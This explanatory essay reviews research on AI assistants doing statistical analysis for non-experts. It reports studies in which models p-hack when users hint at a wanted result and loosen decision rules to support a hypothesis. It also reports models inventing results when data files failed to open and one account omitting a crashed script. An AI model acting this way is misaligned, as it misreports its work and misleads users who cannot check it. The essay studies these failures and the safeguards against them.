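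*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a further round in November, which tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. None of the six met the staff standard, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. Only part of Epoch's work is statistical, so neither round gives an error rate for data analysis. But the October results suggest that leading models still have most difficulty with the judgement that statistics packages left to the user.

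### Looking for patterns in random numbers

The user gives even less guidance by uploading a file and asking what is interesting in it. Kucharski, in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, did this with Claude Code and a file that recorded five demographic characteristics and six measures of behaviour for 100 people. Claude reported that people with more education had fewer leisure activities each month (correlation −0.23, p = .019). It added a graph and speculated about why people with postgraduate degrees didn't quite fit the trend.

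Kucharski had made up the data. The 100 people were simulated and every column was random noise, so there was nothing to find.

Claude said it had looked at all the pairwise correlations. Eleven variables can form 11 × 10 / 2 = 55 pairs, though when Kucharski asked whether the analysis was robust, Claude put the number of tests at about 25. With 25 tests of pure noise, the expected number of p-values of .019 or less is

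25 × .019 = 0.475,

and, if the tests are independent, the probability of at least one is

1 − (1 − .019)²⁵ = 38%.

The same calculation for all 55 pairs, and for the usual threshold of .05, gives:

| | 25 tests | 55 tests |
|---|---|---|
| Expected results at .019 or below | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Chance of at least one | 38% | 65% |
| Expected results at .05 or below | 1.25 | 2.75 |
| Chance of at least one | 72% | 94% |

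A correlation like the one Claude reported is therefore ordinary in random data. When Kucharski raised this, Claude agreed, applied the Bonferroni correction, got an adjusted p-value of .475, and concluded that nothing in the file was significant. As in the eye study, it could do the right check but didn't until someone asked.

In a new session with the same file, Claude reported different findings. It said that women had twice as many leisure activities as men (p = .0001) and that the link between screen time and walking depended on age and occupation. Claude drew a practical lesson from each finding, such as one for public health messages about screens. The p-value of .0001 is odd, because 55 tests on noise would produce one that small in only about 1 in 180 files. Claude may have tried many more comparisons than that, or used a test that didn't suit the data. Kucharski doesn't say which,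 and a user who saw only the answer couldn't have told.

The post has no date and doesn't name the model, and two sessions are too few to show how often this happens. Before AI assistants, researchers using SPSS could also run every correlation and write up the best one, but they had to click through the tests, so they would at least know they had done it.

### The model as a hidden setting

Social scientists also use language models to produce the data they analyse. To test whether one party's manifestos are more right-wing on economics than another's, a researcher needs a label for every sentence. Student assistants used to do this labelling, called annotation, and a language model can do it in minutes. The researcher has to choose a model and write a prompt, and both affect the labels.

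Even a small number of wrong labels can change the conclusion. Suppose people label 200 sentences from each of two parties, and mark 60% of one party's sentences as right-wing and 50% of the other's. The difference has a p-value of about .04. A model that gets a random 10% of the labels wrong would, on average, label 58% and 50% as right-wing, which raises the p-value to about .11, so the real difference is no longer significant.

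Errors that affect one party more than the other can instead create a false difference. Suppose half of each party's sentences are right-wing, but the model mislabels one in five of the first party's other sentences as right-wing, perhaps because it associates that party's vocabulary with the right. It labels everything else correctly, so its accuracy is 95%. But it labels 60% of the first party's sentences as right-wing and 50% of the second's, which looks like a significant difference.

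Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often labels produced by language models lead to wrong conclusions. They took 37 annotation tasks from 21 published studies, had 18 models produce 13 million labels, and used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. They compared the conclusions with those from the reference labels. The best models gave a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses and the smallest for about half. Missing a real difference was more common than finding one that didn't exist. The risk of a wrong conclusion ranged from 5% for recognising humour to over 65% for classifying ideology with some models and prompts, and it approached 70% for results close to the .05 significance threshold.

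Careful prompting didn't help much. The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation in risk, so no style of prompt seems to have been reliably safer. Different prompts and models still led to different mistakes, which lets someone who wants a particular answer look for a combination that gives it. By choosing among the models and a handful of rewordings, Baumann and colleagues could get a significant difference for 94.4% of the hypotheses where no real difference existed. This is p-hacking at an earlier stage, since the researcher tries several ways of producing the data instead of several ways of analysing them.

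An honest researcher who tries only one model and one prompt has still chosen settings, often without thinking of them that way. Some settings, such as how random the model's answers are, have default values that the researcher may never see. The air-pollution researchers had a similar problem with `gam`, but they could at least look up the rule for when their program stopped.

The 18 models ranged from about 1 billion to over 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and all date from 2025 or earlier. More capable models did better in the study, so the 31% is probably too high for the best models of late 2026. It also applies only to annotation, not to all AI-run analyses. Labels from people remain a useful safeguard. With only 100 of them and no AI labels, false positives fell to around 10%, compared with 30–40% when researchers mixed human and AI labels without a statistical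 correction. However, using so few labels makes real differences easier to miss.

Newer studies have found that a similar hidden setting can affect a whole analysis. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* (2026) gave many AI analysts the same data, the same hypothesis and the same quantity to estimate. The analysts still differed in how many variables they adjusted for, which type of regression they used and how they calculated uncertainty. The experimenters had varied the underlying model and the wording of the prompt to see how each affected the conclusions.

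*When AI Analysts Disagree* (November 2026) reports a pilot study in which AI analysts disagreed about as much as teams of human researchers do. Much of the disagreement was between models. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet, for instance, each kept choosing certain measures. Neither is necessarily wrong, because many research questions can be defensibly analyzed in several ways. But a user who always opens the same assistant will keep getting that model's preferences, and asking it again won't reveal them. Trying another company's model might, just as running a factor analysis in both SPSS and R revealed that the results depended on the program.

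In *Benchmarking AI Performance on End-to-End Data Science Projects*, Hughes and Alexander (2026) graded AI models on 40 complete projects. Performance varied considerably between models, although most of the recent ones did well on structured tasks.

### Which of the old errors have become rarer?

None of these studies gave the same data to people using SPSS, so a comparison with the package era involves some guesswork. Reporting errors are probably rarer now. An assistant that takes numbers straight from the program's output is unlikely to report .002 instead of .024, and the eye study found few such errors. One account, though, described a corrected analysis without disclosing that the original script had crashed.

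AI assistants can bring back calculation errors that packages had nearly eliminated, because they often write new code for each analysis, while SPSS runs the same tested routine for everyone. In one run of the eye study, Claude used Python instead of R and divided the patients' follow-up into 83,088 rows, compared with 35,949 in the published analysis. As a result, a measure of how well the model ranked patients rose from 0.749 to 0.867, which made the faulty analysis look better than the correct one. In the same run, Claude got another result backwards, reporting that eyes with better vision at the start kept good vision for a shorter time. It called this paradoxical instead of looking for a mistake.

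AI assistants probably make fewer gross errors in choosing a method than beginners using a menu do. All nine of Claude's plans for the eye data named suitable methods for studying the time until an event, which many SPSS users would have struggled to find. But assistants still make subtler errors, such as treating related measurements as independent or leaving assumptions unchecked.

Most of these tests supplied a sensible aim and graded the work that followed, so it is harder to judge how assistants handle wrong questions. Kucharski's request was an exception, and Claude looked for patterns without asking what they were for.

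Misread p-values also remain a problem. In *Artificial intelligence and dichotomania*, McShane, Gal and Duhachek (2025) gave ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude questions that many researchers had already answered wrongly. One question described a study in which patients in group A lived for 8.2 months on average and patients in group B for 7.5, then asked which group in that study had lived longer. The answer is A whatever the p-value, since 8.2 is more than 7.5. But across the questions, all three models treated results just above and just below .05 or .10 as fundamentally different, much as the researchers had. Adding the American Statistical Association's advice on p-values to the prompt didn't help and may have made the answers worse. Larger and more recent versions weren't consistently better. All the models tested came out before the paper was published in April 2025, and later ones may do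 better.

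## Do AI assistants bend an analysis towards what the user wants?

SPSS gives the same answer to everyone who runs the same test on the same data. A researcher who wants men and women to differ on the sixteen Notre Dame scores gets the same t and p-value as one who hopes they don't. Researchers could still p-hack with a package, for example by dropping an awkward score or switching from a paired test to an unpaired one. But they had to do the searching themselves, and the software had no information about which result they wanted.

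Users often tell an AI assistant what they expect to find, or which result would please their supervisor, and the assistant processes this along with the data. Language models also tend to give users the answers they seem to want, which researchers call sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and Korbak (2023) found that assistants often wrongly admitted mistakes when users questioned them, and repeated errors that users had made. They suspected that the cause was training on people's ratings of a model's answers. Such training, which the menus in a statistics package don't go through, will reward agreement if people prefer answers that agree with them.

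Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) complain in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* that researchers use "sycophancy" for anything from accepting a false claim to praising the user too much. In data analysis, an assistant could bend either the analysis or the conclusion. Suppose a user hopes to find that men score higher, but the correct test, which is paired, gives a p-value of .11. The assistant could bend the analysis by ignoring the pairs and reporting .02. Or it could run the right test and report .11, but bend the conclusion by writing that men clearly score higher.

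### How much do human analysts disagree?

AI runs that reach different conclusions from the same data aren't necessarily biased, because people do this too. In the best-known experiment, 29 teams of researchers tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned than light-skinned players. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* recounts that 20 teams found significant evidence of bias and nine didn't. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, add that the estimated odds ratios ran from 0.89 to 2.93, which means the odds of a red card for dark-skinned players ranged from slightly lower than for light-skinned players to almost three times as high. The spread came from choices such as which other variables to adjust for, and neither the teams' expertise nor their prior beliefs explained it.

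In a later experiment, 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, such as government help for the unemployed. Their estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, but only eight of 72 teams concluded that the hypothesis was right. Beliefs seemed to matter this time, since a reanalysis linked researchers' views on immigration to the specifications they chose. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) used this experiment as a baseline for AI agents.

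### Can a request change the analysis?

In February 2026 Samuel Asher and colleagues tested whether Claude Code and Codex would p-hack. They gave both agents the data from four published political science papers that had found little or no effect. They ran 640 sessions across eight prompts, which differed in how they framed the research and how hard they pressed for a significant result.

As Balani and Panda (2026) summarise in *Reporting Under Pressure*, both agents' estimates held steady under ordinary requests and when the user openly asked for significant results. The agents refused the open request, calling it scientific misconduct. Some less direct wordings weakened this resistance, and the agents then searched systematically through specifications. How far the results moved depended on how many choices the study's design left open.

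The refusals are reassuring, but they deal with a rather unusual user. Few people ask for misconduct outright, and many more say what they are hoping to show. Allen and Peterson tested this everyday kind of request, with simulated data so that they knew the right answer. In their data, 18 of 50 hospitals went through a merger. Prices there eventually rose by 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, and didn't rise at all in three other departments because of the merger. The average rise was therefore

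(8 + 10 + 7) / 3 = 8.3% in the affected departments,

(8 + 10 + 7 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 6 = 4.2% across all six.

The rises also built up slowly, so a sound analysis that averages over the whole period since the merger gives an average rise of only about 2%. An analyst can defend any of these figures as the answer to a slightly different question, so the user's hopes could influence which one the analyst chooses.

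Fourteen models analysed the data after one of three requests. The neutral request was to determine the effect of mergers on prices. In the other two, the user wanted to show either that hospitals had raised prices or that they hadn't. Among the best models, estimates tended to be higher when the user wanted a rise, and were closer to zero when the user wanted none. The models that were most accurate after the neutral request, such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, were often the ones whose estimates shifted most towards zero when the user wanted no rise.

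It seems wrong for an assistant to change the size of an effect to suit a user who can't check the work, because this user will take the number as a measurement. Someone who says "I want to show" may be asking for the best case, as a client asks a lawyer, but Allen and Peterson reply that an assistant can present findings kindly and suggest other analyses without changing the size of the effect.

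The study probably overstates how much the analysis itself changed, though. When a response concluded that mergers had no effect, Allen and Peterson counted its estimate as zero. If a model calculated an estimate of 2% but concluded that there was no effect, its estimate would appear to have fallen to zero even though only its conclusion had changed.

*Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* gives clearer evidence that the analysis can change. It used four models and three datasets, including the football one, in 4,946 runs. Some prompts were neutral, and some expressed scepticism or hope about the hypothesis. Others told the model to look for support for the hypothesis, and the most extreme openly encouraged something like p-hacking. Another language model checked each analysis and rejected a third of them overall, including 23% after the neutral prompt and 57% after the most extreme one.

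Among the analyses that passed, the share supporting the hypothesis was still 34 to 66 percentage points higher after the most extreme prompt than after the sceptical one, depending on the dataset. The models produced this gap through choices that each look ordinary. In a trial of AI coding tools, the models removed extreme values more often when looking for support. In the football data, sceptical runs often accounted for one player appearing in many rows, while the others used less cautious methods. Some of the analyses that the paper calls defensible may have been wrong, because treating a player's rows as unrelated would be much like ignoring the pairs in the Notre Dame exercise.

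### What happens when the user just wants something interesting?

In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (November 2026) tested newer models than those studies did, using simulated data in which every true effect was zero. They asked the agents for one compelling and defensible finding. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54% of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88%. The highest rate among the four agents was 98%.

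On data like these, someone would need about 15 independent tests to have a 54% chance of at least one significant result, about 41 for 88% and about 76 for 98%. The agents' tests weren't independent, so these aren't counts of the tests they ran, but they give an idea of how much the agents selected their results. The agents sometimes corrected their p-values for multiple tests, but this didn't solve the problem because the set of tests they corrected for also depended on what they had seen in the data.

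The user in this experiment hadn't asked for a particular result, and neither had the user in *The era of the statisticAIn?*, where Claude Code found patterns in random numbers. An assistant can therefore mislead a user who hasn't stated a preference if it chooses the question after looking at the data.

Gunsilius and colleagues also measured this selection by resetting the agent and rerunning it on many random parts of the data, which researchers could never do with a human colleague. They then compared how often the agent picked a given analysis when the p-value looked good with how often it picked that analysis overall. A ratio of 1 between the two rates means the result made no difference to the choice.

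On data from a famous study of minimum wages, GPT-6.1-Sol had a ratio of nearly 2 when they asked for the most statistically compelling result, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 kept to the same specification. On the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna had a ratio of 2.42, although it had explicitly tried to limit its own search. The ratio shows how much to discount a p-value. If there is no real effect, a test chosen in advance gives a p-value of .03 or less 3% of the time. With a ratio of 2.42, an analysis that the agent has picked does so

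2.42 × 3% = 7.3% of the time.

So a p-value of .03 from that agent would be weaker evidence than the usual .05.

### Can a request change only the conclusion?

Alizadeh and colleagues looked at the estimates and the verdicts separately. They had Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and Codex (with GPT-5.5) test the immigration hypothesis from scratch, 20 times each with a neutral prompt. They repeated this with a prompt that told the agent it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. In the remaining runs, they asked the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results closest to the hypothesis.

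| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of specifications | about 16 | 53 | 18 |
| Hypothesis supported, neutral prompt | 8 of 72 | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Hypothesis supported, stated belief | – | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Hypothesis supported, asked to favour it | – | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Significant estimates in its favour, neutral prompt | 22% | 19% | 23% |
| The same, asked to favour it | – | 26% | 25% |

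With a neutral prompt, both agents supported the hypothesis about as often as the human teams did. The stated belief changed which methods they used but not their average estimates, and the small rise in supportive verdicts could easily be due to chance. Human teams with anti-immigration views got slightly more negative estimates than neutral teams, but two out of 24 teams supported the hypothesis in each group.

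When Claude Code was asked to favour the hypothesis, the share of its verdicts in favour rose from 10% to 90%. The share of its estimates that supported the hypothesis rose only from 19% to 26%, a change that may be due to chance. Someone who looked only at the estimates would have concluded that the request had almost no effect. The same request hardly changed Codex's verdicts or estimates.

Many of Claude Code's plans set out a rule for reaching a verdict, such as requiring at least four of six estimates to be negative and significant. Eleven of the neutral plans had one, compared with eight of those written after the request to favour the hypothesis. Alizadeh and colleagues attribute the change in verdicts mainly to plans that left the rule out, but their counts suggest another cause as well. None of the 11 neutral runs with a rule supported the hypothesis, whereas at least six of the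 eight with a rule did when asked to favour it. Some of the rules had become easier to satisfy. In one run, 16 of 18 estimates in the hypothesised direction were enough, whether or not they were significant.

Claude Code did what the user asked, so it is hard to call this deception. The harm would come later, if the user passed on the conclusion without mentioning the request. Nobody gave the human teams a similar instruction, so we don't know whether a research assistant whose job depended on the user would have resisted more.

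Balani and Panda removed the analysis altogether. They gave a model a finished summary of results and asked what it meant, so the only thing the model could bend was the interpretation. The experiment crossed four kinds of result with four requests, with 30 responses for each combination. Another language model, which had the correct interpretation, judged whether each response got the facts wrong. These are the shares that did:

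| What the results showed | Neutral | Honest assessment | Look for significance | Criticise harshly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A real effect | 0% | 0% | 3% | 97% |
| An apparent effect with another cause | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| No effect, in a large enough sample | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| No clear effect, in a tiny sample | 3% | 13% | 100% | 70% |

The 100% reflects nearly the opposite of sycophancy. When asked to search for good news, the model mostly did not claim an effect, but it went too far and reported that there was none. With such a tiny sample, the correct conclusion is that nobody can tell whether there is an effect. Only five of the 480 responses made a result sound better than it was.

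Asking the model to look only for weaknesses did more damage, leading it to dismiss a real and consistent effect in 29 of 30 responses. Users who worry about flattery might well ask for this because they think it is the safe option.

The tone changed much more often than the facts. When the results showed no effect in a large enough sample and the user wanted significance, the model never got the facts wrong, but the judge thought its tone had shifted in 90% of responses. A statistician would still find the right conclusion in these responses, but a reader who can't judge the method may rely on the tone. The experiment tested only one model, which Balani and Panda don't name, and the judge could have made mistakes.

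### Why do the studies disagree?

All five studies that compared different requests found at least one that changed the results or the conclusion. They disagree mostly about how much prompting this takes, partly because their requests differed. Asher's agents treated an open demand for significance as misconduct, but when a user in the hospital study said what they wanted to show, the request gave no such warning sign. Alizadeh and colleagues instead told an agent what it believes, which doesn't indicate which result would please the user.

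How much an assistant bends an analysis also depends on how much freedom the data leave it. Balani and Panda's model never misread results that had another obvious cause, whatever the request, and Asher's agents shifted their results less when the design gave them fewer choices. The risk is greatest with a vague question about a large dataset, which is what someone without statistical training is likely to bring.

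The models also differ, and not only by age. Codex resisted a request that Claude Code followed, but in the minimum-wage test an OpenAI model selected on the result and a Claude model didn't. Users can't safely assume that one company's assistants are more honest than another's.

None of these studies used real requests from non-experts. The researchers wrote the prompts, so the results show how wording can affect an analysis, but not how often people use such wording. Many people now have the opportunity to use it. In a survey from early 2026 cited by Gunsilius and colleagues, 20% of quantitative social scientists and 39% of economists regularly used coding agents.

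### Do a few popular models make errors more alike?

A default setting in SPSS pushed everyone who left it alone towards the same mistake. AI agents make their choices afresh each time, which ought to produce more variety. To measure this, Alizadeh and colleagues took pairs of specifications and divided the number of choices the two had in common by the number that appeared in either. These are the median overlaps:

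| Pair of specifications | Overlap |
|---|---|
| Codex and Codex | 70% |
| Claude Code and Codex | 55% |
| Human and human | about 45% |
| Claude Code and Claude Code | about 45% |
| Human and Codex | 45% |
| Human and Claude Code | 38% |

Codex was much more uniform than the human teams, and Claude Code was about as varied. But the two agents, though made by rival companies, resembled each other more than either resembled the human teams. Both also tended to leave out the same things. For example, a quarter of the human teams included Eastern European countries, compared with 10% of Claude Code's runs and 5% of Codex's. If immigration affects attitudes differently in Eastern Europe, researchers would be slow to discover this from a literature written mostly by agents, however many specifications each agent tried.

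Pressure from users could also make errors more alike. The human teams held different views on immigration, so their biases partly cancelled out. An assistant that follows its user's wishes would produce a similar mix if users wanted different things, but in most fields nearly everyone hopes for a significant result. P-hacking by hand had the same one-sided effect, though it took more work and at least some knowledge of which settings to change.

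Users of different assistants may still make different mistakes. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave Claude Code and Codex the same belief, the changes in one agent's methods were almost uncorrelated with the changes in the other's. But comparing two assistants won't expose a mistake that both learned from people, such as the overreliance on the .05 threshold that McShane and colleagues found in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude.

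Counting how many AI runs agree is easy but can mislead. *Living the metascience dream (or nightmare) with AI for science* (Jessica, 2026), a post on the statistician Andrew Gelman's blog, describes asking Claude Code to repeat the analysis in one of Jessica's own papers with many variations. Claude Code summarized the results by reporting how often they were significant. But the specifications weren't a random sample of anything, so 16 significant results out of 20 wouldn't mean the effect was 80% likely to be real. Adding five more versions of a weak model would change the percentage without adding any evidence.

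An AI model's answer can also match the expected one because the model has memorised a published result. In pilot runs for *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, models often gave the published answer about football referees before they had looked at the data. In some runs, a set-up fault prevented the models from opening the data files, but they still wrote confident reports with invented results.

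## Can non-experts tell when an AI-run analysis is wrong, and what helps?

The most direct test used students who were still learning about machine learning. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) gave 24 undergraduates two faulty machine-learning programs to repair, with 10 to 15 minutes for each. One program predicted who earned a high income and the other predicted wine quality. Each contained four planted mistakes. The income program, for example, ignored that one income group was ten times the size of the other.

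The students repaired one program with a chatbot told to endorse their ideas, and the other with a chatbot that had no such instruction. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and received notes on the student's misconceptions from a separate model that could see the solutions. The chatbot without the instruction tended to correct the misconceptions.

Bo and colleagues scored each student by

(student's score − original score) / (best score − original score),

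where the score measures how well the program predicts new cases. If the original program scored 0.40 and a fully repaired one 0.80, a student who reached 0.60 would have made half of the possible gain. With the correcting chatbot, students made 49% of the possible gain on average. With the agreeable one they made 5%, which was statistically indistinguishable from no improvement.

Most students didn't notice that the agreeable chatbot agreed with them too much. Twelve saw no difference between the chatbots, and five noticed only other differences, such as formatting or tone. The other seven described something like excessive agreement. On average, the students rated the two about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable, though they said the correcting chatbot gave them more alternative ideas. One student blamed the poor result with the agreeable chatbot on asking it bad questions. Another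 rejected a correct warning from the correcting chatbot, then rated it unreliable because of the warning.

The gap between 49% and 5% doesn't measure the harm from ordinary sycophancy, because the researchers built one chatbot to be extremely agreeable and helped the other with the solutions. But unlike most users, the students could also see when a change hadn't helped, because their program printed a score whenever they ran it. Someone who asks an assistant to compare the sixteen Notre Dame scores gets a p-value of .02, and nothing in the output shows that the assistant ignored the pairs.

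### Better work without more knowledge

People have good reasons to use these tools anyway. *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, by Wiles, Krayer and colleagues, reports a spring 2024 experiment that gave data-science tasks to consultants at Boston Consulting Group (BCG), most of whom could barely code. A random half could use ChatGPT (GPT-4), and the others had training in ordinary web resources. The analysis covered 487 people, and 44 of the firm's data scientists did the same tasks without AI for comparison.

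ChatGPT raised the consultants' scores by 49 percentage points in coding, 20 in statistics and 18 in prediction. In coding, they went from 63 points below the data scientists to 14 below. Part of the statistics task was to find faults in an analysis plan that an AI might have written. Consultants did better on this task with ChatGPT, so an assistant can help people check a plan when someone has told them to look for problems.

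Afterwards, without AI, everyone answered five technical questions, such as the probability of getting three heads in a row. The ChatGPT group did no better than the other group. They had also become more overconfident about ChatGPT. For each of four problems that ChatGPT couldn't solve, they put its chance of success 5 to 10 points higher than the other group did.

The consultants had only 90 minutes per task and didn't know a test was coming, so they might have learned more under other conditions. But *From More to Better* (2026) cites a newer study by Shen and Tamkin with a similar result. Developers who used AI while learning an unfamiliar programming library understood it less well and were worse at reading and debugging code.

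BCG's own account of the trial offers a possible reason for the differences between tasks. Most consultants had cleaned data before with other tools, so they knew what a correct result should look like even if they couldn't write the code. Both the consultants and ChatGPT were less capable at the prediction task. People with ChatGPT scored higher on average, but they were also more likely to go wrong because of a misunderstanding of the goal.

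### Can people find a flaw when someone warns them?

Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, made checking about as easy as it could be for people without technical training. They showed ten marketing and sales professionals eight AI analyses of a television company's sales, each explained in plain language and containing at least one flaw. A highlighted note warned that the AI often made mistakes, and participants had to restate each analysis's method in their own words. The three who did best earned a bonus worth 75% of the basic pay.

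No participant found the flaws reliably, and all of them missed some that could have led to bad decisions. Many of these flaws could be spotted without knowing statistics. In one task, the AI had to find the best price between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000, and five of the ten participants noticed. Most also missed that the AI ignored holidays when explaining sudden peaks in sales, though it is common knowledge in marketing that holidays matter. Participants were better at criticising what an explanation contained than at noticing what it left out.

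In a second survey, with 18 people, Virk and Liu split each explanation into labelled steps. Eight of nine people caught the pricing error. When each step also listed two alternatives, only four of nine caught it, perhaps because the alternatives were technical and distracting. But the alternatives helped on four other tasks, and the groups were small, so it is hard to say what works. The analyses came from Llama 3.1, an older model, and newer ones may make fewer obvious mistakes.

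The surveys included only flawed analyses, so they couldn't show how often people would reject a sound one. That rate matters more as assistants improve. Suppose a user rejects half of all wrong analyses and a fifth of sound ones. If 20 analyses out of 100 are wrong, the user rejects 10 wrong ones and 16 sound ones. If a better assistant gets only five wrong, the same user rejects two or three wrong ones and 19 sound ones. Telling people to be more suspicious won't solve this unless they also get better at distinguishing wrong analyses from sound ones.

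Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 Americans in May 2025 for *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking said they did so at least sometimes, for instance by looking at other online sources. That is a sensible way to check a date or a quotation, but it doesn't work for a p-value calculated from a user's own data, because no website lists the correct answer.

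### Why a polished analysis is hard to judge

Bad analyses used to contain clues, such as the p-values of 0.0000 that Altman warned reviewers about. An AI assistant will usually write "p < .001", name the test, describe its assumptions and add a tidy graph. None of this shows that the test suits the data, and readers can no longer rely on clumsy presentation to alert them to a bad analysis.

*Vibe Econometrics and the Analysis Contract* (2026) gives the example of an analyst who asks an AI to look for a change in reading results over time. The test moved to a new scale in 2023, with a different cut-off for "proficient". The AI finds a jump and reports it with proper diagnostics and standard errors. The arithmetic is right, but the jump may come entirely from the new scale. A teacher with no statistical training might spot this at once if the report mentioned where the data came from.

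In a user study of AI that extracts data from documents, *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) found that explanations written by a language model let people judge the answers quickly but made them less likely to detect errors. The explanations came from the same kind of system as the answers, so they could be just as fluent when the answers were wrong.

People do better if they can compare the result with something they understand. In *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, Hugie, Hatscher and colleagues (2026) watched ten biologists use Anthropic's Claude Science on their own images of tissue. All ten checked results against the images, and all said that code and a full explanation wouldn't be enough to make them trust a result they couldn't see. One knew that a marker had failed in the laboratory, so they could confirm that the AI was right to flag it.

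Even people with this kind of knowledge can miss errors. The AI chose an unsuitable method for finding the edges of cells, which made some cells look unusually large, but another biologist thought the type of tissue explained their size. Hugie and colleagues didn't audit the results, so they can't say how many errors the biologists caught or missed.

A graph with a line joining each man's score to that of the woman he is paired with could serve as something like a tissue image for the Notre Dame data. It would show eight differences, some negative. But the user would have to know that the pairs matter before asking for this graph.

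### Seven safeguards

Researchers have proposed or tested several safeguards for AI-run analysis. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on models, with no users involved:

| Safeguard | Who or what it was tested on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Saved code and logs | Models, and people from beginners to experts | Somebody has to read them |
| Decision rules fixed in advance | Models only | Writing a good rule takes expertise |
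| Many runs reported together | Models only | Computing, and several answers to interpret |
| A second model as auditor | Mostly models, with a few experts | Another run, and possible false reassurance |
| Preregistering for an unreleased model | Models only | Waiting about two weeks |
| Correction with human labels | Models only | Labelling work and missed effects |
| Asking before computing | No direct test | The user's time and patience |

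### Saved code and fixed rules

An assistant can save every command it runs, along with the output. This takes almost no extra work and, like SPSS syntax, lets other people find out later what was done. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) shows how much a written article can leave out. AI agents tried to reproduce a published study of attitudes to social policy, but neither the article nor its supplement explained four choices about the sample. One was how to treat the code 999,996, which marked people who hadn't stated their household income. The agents guessed, and their samples differed by up to about 1,000 people. The study's original script, which had been saved, recorded all four choices.

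The script helps only readers who can follow it. In Hugie and colleagues' study, eight of the ten biologists had trouble following what the AI was doing. One biologist had to ask what a piece of notation in a command meant.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) tested a more convenient version that links each claim to the code behind it. When all the claims were correct, people tended to rate them as more accurate if they came with links. That is useful only if the links don't also make wrong claims more believable. One wrong claim written for the same project was that email brings in about 45% of traffic from people aged 45 to 70. The code behind it never selected that age group, so a reader would have to notice the missing line to catch the error.

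A decision rule records, before the analysis, which result would count as support for the hypothesis. This should stop an assistant from changing its standard to fit the result. But in the immigration experiment by Alizadeh and colleagues, some of Claude Code's rules became easier to satisfy when the request favoured the hypothesis.

A rule therefore protects the user better if somebody writes it before telling the assistant which answer they want. But a non-expert may write a bad rule, which can commit the user to the wrong test, just as a preregistered plan can.

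### Many runs and a second model

Since an AI analysis is easy to repeat, the user could ask for twenty and report them all. Varying the model and the wording of the request would show how much the conclusion depends on choices that a single report leaves out. *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset* recommends treating a conclusion as a range of results from plausible analyses. Each run in that study had a one-hour limit.

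The number of runs that agree is weak evidence that a result is right, because the runs may share a mistake. Suppose twelve of twenty runs give a p-value of .02 for the Notre Dame scores, eight give .11, and the majority is wrong. The disagreement is still useful if the report shows that the eight runs treated the scores as pairs, because the user can then check whether they were pairs. Nobody seems to have tested whether non-experts would look for the reason behind a disagreement or go with the majority.

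A second model can also audit the first. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, the auditor scored each run on 13 aspects of the method. It read the entire record of the run, including the code and its output, so it could catch invented results that look fine in the report alone. Two of the researchers checked a sample of its verdicts and found no disagreement that would have changed the study's findings. In under 1% of analyses, the auditor missed that a model had confused which direction of effect supported the hypothesis.

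Claude Sonnet 4.5 audited the analyses and was also one of the four models that ran them. It rejected 18% of its own runs, the lowest share for any model, and 48% of the runs by the model with the highest share. Sonnet may have done the best work, but a model could also miss mistakes that it tends to make itself, so an auditor from another company seems safer.

An auditor also can't tell from one sound analysis whether somebody chose it for its result. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI analysts with opposing attitudes reached different conclusions from the same data, and an AI reviewer passed both sides' work at similar rates. Three raters with PhD-level training in statistics also assessed each of 40 analyses, and for 31 of these, two out of three raters found no major error. So a pass from an auditor, human or AI, doesn't mean that another defensible analysis would reach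 the same conclusion.

Auditors can miss substantive problems as well. *Jagged AI in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) compared people's reviews of data-analysis projects with four AI agents' reviews of the same projects. It examined 271 problems that people had raised and all four agents had missed. Of these, 77 concerned the interpretation of statistical or scientific results. Others required knowledge of the data, such as recognising that a share split had distorted a series of stock prices. The 271 include only the agents' misses, so they don't show what share of all problems the agents found.

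There is little evidence on how people use an AI auditor. In the study of biologists, seven people consulted Claude Science's built-in reviewer, and in 13 of 18 cases they only glanced at it. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested an audit agent with eight machine-learning researchers, who looked for 36 planted errors in an AI-written paper. The researchers were experts, and eight people in two groups are too few to show whether the agent helps.

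### Preregistering for a model that doesn't exist yet

Preregistration offers less protection when a language model produces the data, because a researcher can privately try prompts until one gives the wanted result and then preregister that prompt. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) propose that the researcher register the prompt, the settings, the analysis and a list of acceptable kinds of model, then run everything on the first acceptable model released afterwards. The researcher can't tune the prompt to that model because it isn't available at the time of registration.

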